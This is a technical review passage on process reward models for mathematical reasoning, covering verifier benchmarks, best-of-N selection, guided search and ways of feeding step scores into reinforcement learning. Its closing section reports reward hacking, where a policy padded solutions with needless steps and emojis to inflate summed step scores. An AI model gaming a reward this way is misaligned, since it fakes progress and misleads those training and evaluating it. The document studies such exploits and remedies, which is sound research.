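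Taking a majority vote over more checks does not solve this, because voting helps only when each check catches the mistake more than half the time. If each of nine independent checks misses a mistake 30% of the time, the majority misses it about 10% of the time, but if each misses it 60% of the time, the majority misses it about 73% of the time.

The training data for GenPRM could contain such errors, because the models that wrote, continued and judged the solutions all came from the Qwen family. The method offers some protection, because the sampled labels depend on reference answers that no model supplied. Running a program also catches faulty arithmetic, but not a misunderstanding that appears in both the program and the solution.

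So far, there is only indirect evidence of how large the problem is. Liu and colleagues find that, on mathematics and code, models that reason better also tend to judge better. This suggests that a judge is weakest on the problems it can't solve itself, which are often the ones a similar policy gets wrong.

However, a model's ability to check solutions is only loosely related to its ability to solve problems. When Fan and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model to solve problems instead of checking solutions, its ProcessBench score barely changed, from 63.8 to 62.8. TIPS raised the score to 77.7 without improving the model's ability to solve problems from AIME 2026, a competition for American high-school students. Yuan and colleagues' best verifier even became worse at solving problems as it learned to check solutions. It solved 45.2% of MATH problems before this training and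 25.8% afterwards. A model can therefore learn to catch mistakes without becoming better at solving problems, which gives some hope that it could learn to catch its own mistakes.

*ScalePRM*, which labels steps by a majority vote of 16 checks, comes closest to testing directly whether a judge is more likely to miss its own mistakes. When the model that wrote the solutions also checked them, the resulting verifier scored 65.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 67.5 when a larger model did the checking. But the solutions in ProcessBench come from twelve models, so the test mixes many kinds of mistakes. A direct test would compare how often a judge misses mistakes in its own solutions with how often it misses equally difficult ones in solutions from unrelated models.

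## How well do step verifiers find errors and pick good solutions?

Step verifiers have become good at finding the first mistake in a short mathematical solution. They have improved much less at picking good solutions, because that only requires telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Finding the first mistake

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test of how well verifiers find errors. It has 3,400 solutions written by twelve Qwen and Llama models. Of these, 400 are to GSM8K problems and 1,000 each are to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the last two largely at olympiad level. Half of the solutions in each set reach the right answer. The verifier must identify the first wrong step or report that every step is correct. Steps after the first error aren't scored, because it's unclear whether a step that follows validly from a false one should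 count as correct.

Experts with doctoral-level training labelled the solutions, using reference solutions to help them. Three experts read each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed. The discarded solutions probably include many of the hardest to judge, so the test may somewhat overstate how well verifiers perform.

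Among solutions with correct final answers, the share with flawed reasoning rose with problem difficulty, from 3.5% on GSM8K to 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. On Omni-MATH, a reward for the final answer would therefore go to slightly more flawed solutions than sound ones. The solutions come from 2024 models, and stronger models may make these errors less often.

F1 is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracies on flawed and on sound solutions. A verifier that locates 60% of the first errors and approves 90% of the sound solutions gets 2 × 0.60 × 0.90 / (0.60 + 0.90) = 0.72, usually reported as 72. One that approves everything gets 0. On Omni-MATH, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd's data approved 95% of the sound solutions but located only 4% of the errors, for an F1 of 7.7. The overall score is the unweighted average of the F1 scores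 on the four sets, so the set of 400 grade-school solutions counts as much as a set of 1,000 olympiad ones.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that a verifier that guesses errors by position alone does no better than chance, even though many of the mistakes come early. The best such guess located 19% of the errors on GSM8K and 22.5% on Omni-MATH, while a small Qwen model that read the solutions located 52% and 33%.

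The table gives F1 scores for verifiers with different kinds of labels. "Distilled" labels come from another model's judgements.

| Verifier | Labels | Year | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd's data | Sampled | 2025 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K | Human | 2024 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Sampled and distilled | 2025 | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
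| TIPS, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Outcomes, with written checks | 2026 | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | None, prompted as a judge | 2026 | 89.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | None, prompted as a judge | 2026 | 85.3 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| o1-mini | None, prompted as a judge | 2024 | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Only the first two rows isolate the effect of the labels, because they share a base model. The TIPS verifier has a newer base model, but that alone doesn't explain its lead, since Fan and colleagues report that the same model scored 60.3 before its training. Gan and colleagues conclude from their experiments that step annotations remain particularly important for this test. TIPS is a strong exception, at least for verifiers that write out their checks.

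The oldest judge, o1-mini, has the highest score, 87.9, perhaps because OpenAI built it to reason at length before answering. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.8 for a more recent verifier with 14 billion parameters. None of these comparisons includes the strongest general models of late 2026, so a prompted judge could probably score higher than 87.9.

Small differences between scores from different papers mean little. EurusPRM-Stage2, an implicit PRM, scored 31.3 in the Qwen team's tests and 46.6 in those of Fan and colleagues. Verifiers of this type return a number, and researchers must choose a cut-off to turn it into a verdict. Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 on the GSM8K part of the test, while Jia and colleagues used the MATH part, so both tuned the verifier on some of the test data.

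### Other kinds of fault

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, test what ProcessBench leaves out, including useless steps and steps after the first mistake. They took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to contain a chosen kind of fault. The test has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels, in nine categories that form three groups:

- Simplicity covers redundant steps and circular reasoning.
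- Soundness covers false statements, contradictions between steps, rules applied where they don't hold, and false claims made with great confidence.
- Sensitivity covers missing conditions and subtly altered statements. It also includes correct alternative solutions, which the verifier should accept.

The PRMBench score is a weighted average of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct steps and one for recognising faulty ones. Random guessing scores 50 and people score 83.8. The best models in the original study, o1-mini and a Gemini 2.0 reasoning model, both scored 68.8, although o1-mini's score covers only a sample of the test. GPRM has since reached 74.6. Its training data included inserted mistakes and PRM800K, the source of PRMBench's solutions, so some of its lead may come from familiarity with similar data.

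Several verifiers approved almost every step. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of correct steps but flagged only 21.2% of faulty ones. Redundant steps were especially hard to detect. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scored 73.7 on false statements but 50.4, about chance, on redundant steps. This is partly because the test counts redundancy as an error, while the Qwen PRM learned to judge correctness, and redundant steps are usually correct.

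The errors are also artificial. Reviewers checked a tenth of the problems and accepted just over 92% of GPT-4o's changes as correct and reasonable, so even a perfect verifier would probably score below 100.

### Why better error-finding may not improve selection

Fan and colleagues had verifiers choose among eight solutions by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy. Best-of-8 accuracy is the average over five mathematics tests.

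| Method | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | – | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, sampled labels | 61.7 | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, prompted only | 63.8 | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted only | 60.3 | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, TIPS | 77.7 | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, TIPS | 85.2 | 73.3% |
| Perfect choice | – | 78.1% |

TIPS raised the Thinking model's F1 by about 25 points and its best-of-8 accuracy by half a point. Choosing perfectly among the eight solutions would have added almost five more points to accuracy. To choose a solution, the system first keeps those whose final answer the verifier judges correct, then compares their average step labels.

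A verifier can be good at picking solutions but poor at finding errors. For example, a hypothetical verifier could give every step a score of 0.90 except the last, which gets 0.95 if the answer is right and 0.05 if it is wrong. If the system ranks solutions by their lowest step score, this verifier picks a right answer whenever there is one, but it locates a mistake only if the mistake is in the last step.

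Real PRMs can drift towards this pattern when developers tune them for best-of-N. Whether the system multiplies the step scores or takes the minimum, the lowest score strongly affects a solution's rank, so a low score on any step helps best-of-N when the final answer is wrong. The easiest step to mark down is the one that states the answer. Training on sampled labels has a similar effect, because once a solution has stated its answer, its value is either 1 or 0. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues at Qwen found that four open PRMs often gave their lowest score to the last step.

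Rejecting a right answer because of a faulty step can hurt selection if the verifier then picks a wrong answer whose mistake it missed. Many PRMs rarely catch faulty steps in solutions that reach the right answer. On such solutions in ProcessBench, Math-Shepherd's PRM found the first error 13.9% of the time, averaged over the benchmark's four sets, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM found it 58.1% of the time.

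Song and colleagues ranked seven PRMs by their PRMBench scores and by their results in best-of-8 selection, and found almost no relation between the two rankings (Somers' D was −0.05, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order). Math-Shepherd's PRM scored lowest on PRMBench but did better in best-of-8 selection than the Qwen PRM that scored highest. However, all seven were within 2.4 points of one another in best-of-8, so their order there may be largely chance.

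A verifier can also pick good solutions without judging their steps. Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, trained a network of about 2 million parameters on outcome labels to rank solutions using the policy's internal activations. In 15 of 16 settings, it matched or beat a 55-million-parameter verifier that reads text. A high best-of-N score is therefore weak evidence that a verifier can judge steps. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* recommends reporting a step-level score alongside the best-of-N score.

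### Search guided by step scores

A verifier can also intervene while the policy is still writing. In greedy guided search, the policy proposes several next steps, the verifier keeps one, and the policy continues from it. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues compared this search, using eight candidates, with best-of-8 on six mathematics tests. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged 41.0% with a single attempt and 48.0% with a majority vote over eight.

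| Verifier | Best-of-8 | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 43.1% | 40.4% |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 44.3% | 43.0% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 47.0% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K | 47.7% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 48.0% | 46.8% |
| R-PRM-7B-DPO | 49.6% | 49.4% |
| GPRM-4B | 50.1% | 55.0% |

Guided search was less accurate than best-of-8 with all six older verifiers, and less accurate than the majority vote with five of them. With ReasonEval-7B, it was slightly less accurate than a single unguided attempt.

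One likely reason is that errors accumulate. If the verifier keeps a good step 95% of the time and the policy never recovers from a bad one, the probability that a ten-step search keeps only good steps is 0.95^10, about 60%. Best-of-8 makes only one choice, among complete solutions. The beam searches in Yu et al. and Setlur et al. did improve accuracy, but they kept several partial solutions at once and used verifiers trained to estimate value or progress.

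More search can also make a flawed verifier's choices worse. Suppose 10% of a policy's solutions are right, 89% are wrong and get low scores, and 1% are wrong but contain something that makes the verifier score them above every right solution. Best-of-N succeeds only if the sample contains at least one right solution and no misleading ones. The probability of this is 0.99^N − 0.89^N.

| Solutions sampled | Chance of choosing a right one |
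|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 8 | 53% |
| 32 | 70% |
| 128 | 28% |

At first, sampling more solutions helps because it makes finding a correct one more likely. Later, extra samples mostly add wrong solutions that the verifier may score too highly. How soon this happens depends on how common such solutions are. The PRM of Lightman and colleagues was still extending its lead over the ORM at 1,860 solutions per problem, so a good verifier can still choose well among many samples on familiar kinds of problems.

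Verifiers also tend to score too high when a stronger policy than the one in use supplied their training labels. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error into two parts:

score − value for the current policy = (score − value for the labelling policy) + (value for the labelling policy − value for the current policy)

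If a verifier scores a step 0.80, but the current policy would succeed from there only 40% of the time, the verifier overestimates the chance of success by 0.40. If the labelling policy would succeed 75% of the time, 0.05 of that error comes from the verifier's own inaccuracy and 0.35 from the change of policy. Overestimating every candidate equally would not change their ranking, but overestimating some more than others can, for example when some candidates start an approach that only the labelling policy could finish.

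Qiao and colleagues studied problems with images, where using an ordinary PRM to choose among 16 solutions barely beat a majority vote on average accuracy (55.0% against 54.3%) and did worse on two of the four tests. They trained several scoring outputs on one model and gave more weight to those that seemed reliable for a given step. They then shifted weight towards the lower scores by multiplying each output's weight by e^(−score/β) and rescaling. With two equally reliable scores of 0.90 and 0.50 and a β of 0.2, the combined score is about 0.55 instead of 0.70. This lowers the combined score most for steps on which the outputs disagree. The method raised average accuracy to 56.5%.

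### Long traces with detours

ProcessBench solutions average between five and nine steps, and fewer than one in ten has 15 or more. Reasoning models write much longer traces, often with false starts, and a verifier often needs the later lines to tell a trial from a mistake. Suppose a trace reads "try x = 3", then "that gives 10 instead of 12", then "so x must be larger". A verifier that has read only the first line may report a mistake, although the model is testing a value. If the first line had instead stated that x is 3, it would be a real mistake, which the model then corrects.

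A conventional PRM scores each step from the problem and the text up to that point. GPRM also uses the steps that follow and its own judgments of earlier steps. For each step, it writes four checks: whether the step agrees with earlier steps, is supported by later ones, is valid on its own, and helps answer the original question.

When the verifier was not given the later steps, it located the first error in 49.2% of cases, put it in the wrong place in 37.6% and missed it in 13.2%. When it was given them, the share of misplaced errors fell to 15.7%. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues attribute this largely to the verifier no longer marking detours as errors.

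Detours are probably only part of the explanation. Removing the later steps also lowered GPRM's score on ProcessBench from 72.3 to 56.3, even though ProcessBench solutions are short and mostly come from models that seldom backtrack. Later steps may also expose an ordinary mistake, for instance by leading to an impossible result. Prompted judges and TIPS have the same advantage, since they read the whole solution before labelling any step.

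GPRM's training data included few mistakes that were later corrected. In the first stage, a larger model inserted an error into a solution and carried its effects through the later steps. In the second, the researchers completed unfinished PRM800K solutions. If a solution contained a wrong step, they kept only completions that ended in a wrong answer. It is therefore uncertain how well GPRM judges a real mistake that the solution later corrects.

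In best-of-8, the solutions are already complete, so having GPRM read the later steps added only 15.9% to the number of tokens, and it raised accuracy from 47.8% to 50.0%. In live search, the later steps don't exist yet, so the policy has to finish all eight candidates before GPRM can score the current step of each. The system then keeps one step, and the policy writes new endings for the next eight candidates. This increased the tokens per problem by 71.7%, from about 152,000 to 262,000, and the waiting time by 42.4%, from 17.7 to 25.2 seconds. Accuracy rose from 48.6% to 55.0%.

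Some of that gain may come from the extra attempts. On the AMC23 test, the search with the larger GPRM solved 87.5% of the problems, while a perfect choice among eight ordinary solutions would have solved 82.5%. The search had in effect tried more than eight solutions. A majority vote with the same token budget would be a fairer comparison than the vote over eight.

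## How do step scores enter the reinforcement learning update?

Best-of-N and search leave the policy as it is. In training, step scores have to change how likely the policy is to write each token. The usual procedure has four stages:

1. The PRM scores each step of a sampled solution, and the training software attaches the score to the step's last token. Every other token gets a reward of 0.
2. Each token's return is the sum of all rewards from that token to the end of the solution.
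3. Subtracting a baseline from the return gives the token's advantage.
4. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable.

The policy's parameters move in the direction

Σ A_t ∇ log π(token t | problem and earlier tokens), summed over all tokens t

Here A_t is the token's advantage, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters to make that token more probable. The return leaves out earlier scores because a token can't affect them. It includes later scores because a step that looks sound may still lead to a dead end.

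### GRPO with step scores

Ordinary GRPO gives every token of a solution the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version for step scores. It pools the scores of all steps in all the solutions to a problem and computes

normalised score = (score − mean of the pooled scores) / (standard deviation of the pooled scores)

advantage of a token = sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later steps

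Suppose a policy writes two solutions of two steps each. The four scores in this table have a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of about 0.27.

| Solution | Step | Score | Normalised score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | +0.93 | +1.49 |
| A | 2 | 0.8 | +0.56 | +0.56 |
| B | 1 | 0.7 | +0.19 | −1.49 |
| B | 2 | 0.2 | −1.67 | −1.67 |

The first step of solution B scored above the mean, but training discourages it because of the step that followed. In solution A, the first step gets credit for both steps, so training reinforces it more than twice as strongly as the second step.

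If only A had the right answer, an outcome reward would give every token of A an advantage of +1 and every token of B an advantage of −1. If both answers were wrong, every advantage would be 0. The step advantages would be the same in both cases because their formula doesn't use the final answer.

Adding up scores amplifies the PRM's errors, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). In the table, if the PRM mistakenly raised A's last score, the advantage of the step before it would also rise.

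In early experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, *DeepSeekMath* found that step scores worked better than a single score per solution. Both kinds of score came from learned models, so the experiment didn't compare step scores with an exact check of the answer. The developers also retrained the reward model on the policy's newer solutions, mixing in 10% of older data. Two rounds of this retraining improved a 7-billion-parameter policy, with most of the gain in the first.

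### PRIME

Retraining an ordinary PRM during reinforcement learning requires new step labels for each batch. PRIME, introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), avoids this by using the implicit PRM described earlier, which learns from outcome labels alone. The training run already produces those labels when it checks the answers. Step labels might not have helped much, since Yuan and colleagues found that adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve their implicit PRM.

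PRIME starts with three copies of one language model: the policy, the PRM and a fixed reference model. Each round then works as follows:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems.
2. A rule gives each mathematics answer 1 or 0, and each program the share of tests that it passes.
3. The system drops problems that the policy solves too often or too rarely.
4. Each remaining token gets the implicit PRM's usual reward, based on the ratio of its probability under the PRM to its probability under the reference model.
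5. The PRM trains on the outcomes of these solutions.
6. The policy trains on the token rewards and the outcome rewards together.

At first the PRM and the reference model are identical, so every token reward is zero. The rewards become informative only as the PRM learns from the policy's successes and failures.

The advantage of token t is

A_t = Σ γ^(s−t) (r_s − b) + (R − R_others), summed over tokens s from t to the end

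Here r_s is the reward of token s, and b is the average token reward in the other solutions to the problem. R is the solution's outcome reward, R_others is the average outcome reward of the other solutions, and γ is the discount factor. If one of four solutions is right, the outcome part is 1 for that solution and −0.33 for each of the others. Cui and colleagues compute the two parts separately because mixing the raw values can make training unstable.

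Cui and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fine-tuned it on 230,000 examples and tested it on five mathematics and two programming benchmarks. Average accuracy was 28.8% before reinforcement learning. After 240 steps it was 41.0% with PRIME and 36.9% with outcome rewards alone, and 592 steps of PRIME raised it to 43.9%. PRIME reached the same training reward as outcome rewards alone in 40% of the steps. Cui and colleagues report that each PRIME step took 24% longer, but their timings of 680 seconds with PRIME and 531 without give 28%. With either figure, PRIME needed about half as much time to reach that reward.

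The gain depended on which algorithm turned rewards into updates. The version above uses RLOO, which compares each solution's reward with the average reward of the others. REINFORCE is the basic policy gradient method and uses no baseline.

| Algorithm | Outcome rewards only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9% | 41.0% |
| Proximal Policy Optimization | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| GRPO | 36.1% | 37.8% |
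| REINFORCE | 36.0% | 37.8% |

Updating the PRM was essential. Cui and colleagues also tried a PRM trained in advance on 500,000 additional solutions by other models. When they kept it fixed, it became steadily worse at telling the policy's right solutions from its wrong ones. It improved when they updated it, but an updated PRM that started as a copy of the policy still gave better results. They suspect this is because the copy had trained only on the policy's own solutions. Making the PRM smaller or larger than the policy brought no clear benefit.

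PRIME was also much faster than VinePPO, which estimates values by sampling continuations. On a 1.1-billion-parameter model, PRIME reached 18.8% accuracy in 1.2 hours, while VinePPO took 13.9 hours to reach 18.4%. PRIME learned faster at first when it started from a base model without fine-tuning, but progress levelled off after about 50 steps. Cui and colleagues think this may be because the solutions became less varied.

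It is less clear that PRIME works by assigning credit to the right tokens. In the REINFORCE version without a discount, the token rewards from t onwards add up to

(PRM's score for the whole solution) − (PRM's score for the text before token t)

Subtracting the second term leaves the expected update unchanged, as with a policy's own progress. On average, this version of PRIME therefore trains the policy on the outcome reward plus a learned score for the whole solution, and the token-level detail affects only the noise in the update.

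In one ablation, using the PRM only as a baseline gave 36.6%, and using it as a reward gave 37.8%. The two advantages differ by the PRM's score for the whole solution. Cui and colleagues describe the token rewards as potential-based shaping, but the potential ends at that score instead of returning to zero. Shaping's guarantee therefore doesn't apply, and an inaccurate PRM could change which policy is best. This is another reason to keep updating the PRM.

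### Weighted sums

Few researchers train on step scores alone when they can reliably check outcomes. *PRPO* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy trained only on step scores wrote shorter and shorter answers until they were meaningless strings. Methods that combine step scores with outcome rewards differ most when all sampled solutions to a problem are right or all are wrong, because the outcome reward then provides no training signal in GRPO.

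| Method | Mixed group | All wrong | All right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Outcome and step scores | Step scores | Step scores |
| Gate | Outcome only | Step scores | No learning |
| Centring | Outcome and step scores | Step scores, relative to the group's average | Step scores, all positive |
| Filter | Outcome only, on selected solutions | No learning | No learning |

The weighted sum is the simplest. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), which trains a very small Qwen model, uses

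reward = λ × (share of correct steps) + (1 − λ) × (outcome reward)

with λ set to 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. A small λ seems to keep the step scores in check, but in a group of wrong solutions it has no effect. Suppose four wrong solutions have process scores of 0.60, 0.62, 0.62 and 0.64. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels λ, and the advantages come out as −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. In a group where half the solutions are right, a right answer earns only +1. A difference of 0.02 from the average, which may be noise, would thus move the policy more than a right answer.

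Standardising the two signals separately and then adding them avoids this. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, computes

advantage of a step = (standardised outcome reward) + α × (standardised step score)

so α still limits the step scores when every attempt fails. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) combines the rewards before computing returns. It places the outcome reward on the last step, which puts it in the return of every step. If all attempts share the same outcome, subtracting the group's average removes it, and only the step scores distinguish the attempts.

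Simply adding step scores to the outcome reward has done badly in direct tests. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) added 0.8 times the average step score to the outcome reward. All three policies they trained this way were 1.9 to 7.9 points less accurate than with the outcome reward alone.

### A gate

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) use step scores in *VeriGate* only when every sampled solution to a problem is wrong. If some are right and some are wrong, the update is ordinary GRPO. If all are right, the policy learns nothing from the problem. They reason that the outcome check is more trustworthy than a PRM, so the PRM's scores should never override it. All-wrong groups are common. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy got no right answer on 46% of MATH problems and on 83% of those in DAPO-MATH, a harder set.

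When the gate is open, VeriGate adds each step's score to the scores of all later steps, then normalises these sums across the group. *DeepSeekMath* normalises before adding, and this changes the advantages. For the two solutions in the earlier example, VeriGate's advantages would be +1.50 and −0.19 for A, and 0 and −1.31 for B. The second step of A now has a negative advantage despite its score of 0.8, because a later step's sum includes fewer scores.

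Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every sum in a group, or multiplying every sum by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. A stylistic habit that changed the sums in either way would therefore not affect the advantages once all the solutions shared it. However, a habit that raised every step's score equally would still affect them, because sums that start at earlier steps include more scores. This effect would cancel if the scores were normalised before they were summed.

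The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, trained using the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM. Average accuracy on six tests rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the smaller policy and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger one. The abstract reports gains of about 20% and 12% because it averages the relative gains on each test. On the 30-problem AIME test, one more solved problem counts as a 50% gain for the larger policy.

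The ablations on the smaller policy suggest that the gate matters more than assigning credit to individual steps.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Product of the step scores, no gate | 10.0% |
| Product of the step scores, with gate | 26.7% |
| Summed step scores, no gate | 21.7% |
| Separate step scores, with gate | 25.3% |
| Summed step scores, with gate (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

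VeriGate gets about two thirds of its improvement from using the gate with a single score for the whole solution. If the gate is removed, even the step-level version does worse than ordinary GRPO.

With this gate, the PRM controls the updates on the hardest problems, even though Agrawal and colleagues found that PRM scores matched correctness much less well on hard test sets than on MATH. They acknowledge that a systematic bias in the PRM can still affect these updates.

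By contrast, *PAPO* (2026) compares process scores only among solutions with correct answers. This prevents the policy from earning a process reward for a convincing but wrong solution, and it can favour a sound solution over one that was right by luck. However, the process scores have no effect when every solution is wrong.

### Centring the scores of wrong solutions

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use process scores in every group but adjust them according to the outcome. Their rule is

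advantage = (standardised outcome reward) + λ × (adjusted process score)

The adjusted score is the process score for a correct solution, and the process score minus the average process score of the group's wrong solutions for a wrong one.

The adjustment matters because PRMs often give wrong solutions high scores. In one problem, the task was to find the largest value of (wx + xy + yz) / (w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. The policy's tidy argument wrongly treated all four numbers as equal and gave 3/4, while the correct answer is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The argument had a process score of 0.736. Subtracting 0.643, the average for the group's wrong solutions, reduced the bonus to 0.093.

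Rezaei Ravari and colleagues centre by subtracting the average only from wrong solutions. This reduces noise, but it also removes a general push towards wrong solutions, which is probably its main benefit. They argue that centring only reduces noise and leaves the expected update unchanged, which would be true if they subtracted the average from all solutions.

Each solution gets a single process score, so the method doesn't assign credit to separate steps. It computes this score by dividing the step scores into windows of three and penalising windows in which the scores vary. A window with scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 counts as about 0.47, although the average is 0.70.

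They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy and compared the method with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses only outcomes.

| Training | Solutions per problem | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 8 | 68.4% |
| Outcome only | 16 | 69.7% |
| Full method | 8 | 74.9% |
| Without the penalty for varying scores | 8 | 71.8% |
| Without centring | 8 | 67.8% |

In a separate comparison with four solutions per problem, the full method scored 74.1%, and rewarding each step separately scored 65.7%. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the method scored highest on MATH-500, at 81.5%, but on the AMC 2023 competition it scored 57.0%, while an outcome-only run scored 66.0%. The comparisons by number of solutions also leave out the compute needed to run the PRM.

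### Filtering the training samples

Ye and colleagues keep step scores out of the reward. The policy generates more solutions than the update needs, and a filter selects which ones to keep, based partly on the PRM's step scores. Suppose the policy generates 16 solutions, six right and ten wrong, and the update needs eight. The filter keeps the four right solutions with the highest average step scores and the four wrong ones with the lowest. GRPO then trains the policy on these eight using only the outcome reward. The filter also ranks solutions lower if they have only one step or too many.

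The filter is meant to remove solutions in which only the answer or only the reasoning is right, such as a right answer reached by a false argument. In 2,000 samples from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a Claude model judged 26% of the right answers to have flawed reasoning. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the right answers removed 66% of the flawed ones, which would cut the flawed share from 26% to about 18%. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50% of them.

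Ye and colleagues also tested a version that uses step scores only for correct solutions and picks incorrect ones at random. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Policy | Outcome only | Weighted sum | Filter, right solutions only | Filter, right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
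| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Filtering only the right solutions beat the outcome reward for every policy. Also filtering the wrong ones helped the larger Qwen policy but hurt Llama. The PRM came from the Qwen family, and Ye and colleagues suggest that filtering only right solutions is safer when the PRM is less reliable for the policy. With a much smaller PRM, the 7-billion-parameter policy still reached 51.0%. Claude found flawed reasoning in 6% of that policy's right answers after training, compared with 8% after ordinary GRPO.

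Filtering takes more computation than ordinary GRPO for the same number of training samples, but it still scored almost two points higher when both used the same total computation. On hard problems, it has the fewest correct solutions to choose from. If only three of the 16 solutions are right, the filter keeps all three, including any with flawed reasoning.

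## How do policies exploit step scorers, and what limits it?

Suppose the training reward is the sum of the step scores. A solution with ten steps scored 0.7 each gets 7.0, while one with five steps scored 0.8 each gets 4.0. The policy therefore receives more reward for writing more steps, even if they are worse.

Averaging the step scores removes the reward for length, but easy steps still raise the average. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.70. Adding six restatements of the problem, each scored 0.98, raises the average to 0.89 without fixing the step that scored 0.3.

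Dividing each step's reward by the number of steps can instead push the policy toward fewer steps. If every step is correct, a one-step solution earns 1 and a four-step solution earns 0.25 per step, so both total 1. But step-level GRPO normalises the individual rewards first, then computes each step's advantage by adding the normalised rewards from that step onward. The five rewards have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the reward of 1 normalises to +2 and each reward of 0.25 to −0.5. The single step therefore gets an advantage of +2, while the first step of the longer solution gets −2.

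These faults lie in the formulas that turn scores into rewards, so they would remain even if every score were accurate. Real verifiers also make mistakes, which give the policy more to exploit.

### Needless steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with Proximal Policy Optimization. They added the PRM's score for every step to the reward for a right answer. The PRM was trained on labels made by the Math-Shepherd method.

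The policy began to write many short steps that did not advance the solution. When asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, it wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", which the PRM scored between 0.96 and 0.98. Later steps were a single word or an emoji, and the PRM scored them between 0.12 and 0.20. Because no score was negative, each of these steps still added to the total. The return for this solution was 146.42, while the reward for a correct answer was only 5.

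| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Right answers only | 30.6% |
| Right answers and an ORM's score | 30.6% |
| Right answers and step scores, after one pass through the data | 11.2% |
| Right answers and normalised step scores, after five passes | 12.4% |
| Right answers and step scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| Right answers and step scores with Delta | 30.7% |
| Right answers and step scores with Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

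Normalising the step scores only delayed the damage. After two passes, accuracy was still 29.7%.

Clip and Delta are the two remedies that Gao and colleagues proposed. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with 0:

reward = min(score − η, 0)

With a threshold of 0.7, for example, a step scored at 0.98 receives a reward of 0, and one scored at 0.12 receives −0.58. Extra steps can't raise the total, and poor ones lower it. But a solution with hardly any steps can also reach the maximum total of 0, so the incentive to solve the problem has to come from the outcome reward.

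Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one. It leaves the second-to-last step's score unchanged and gives the last step 0, because the outcome reward already covers it. For a solution with four steps:

| Step | PRM score | Delta reward | Return, without the outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

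The intermediate scores cancel, as they do with progress rewards, but here the return for each step before the last is that step's own score, no matter how many steps follow.

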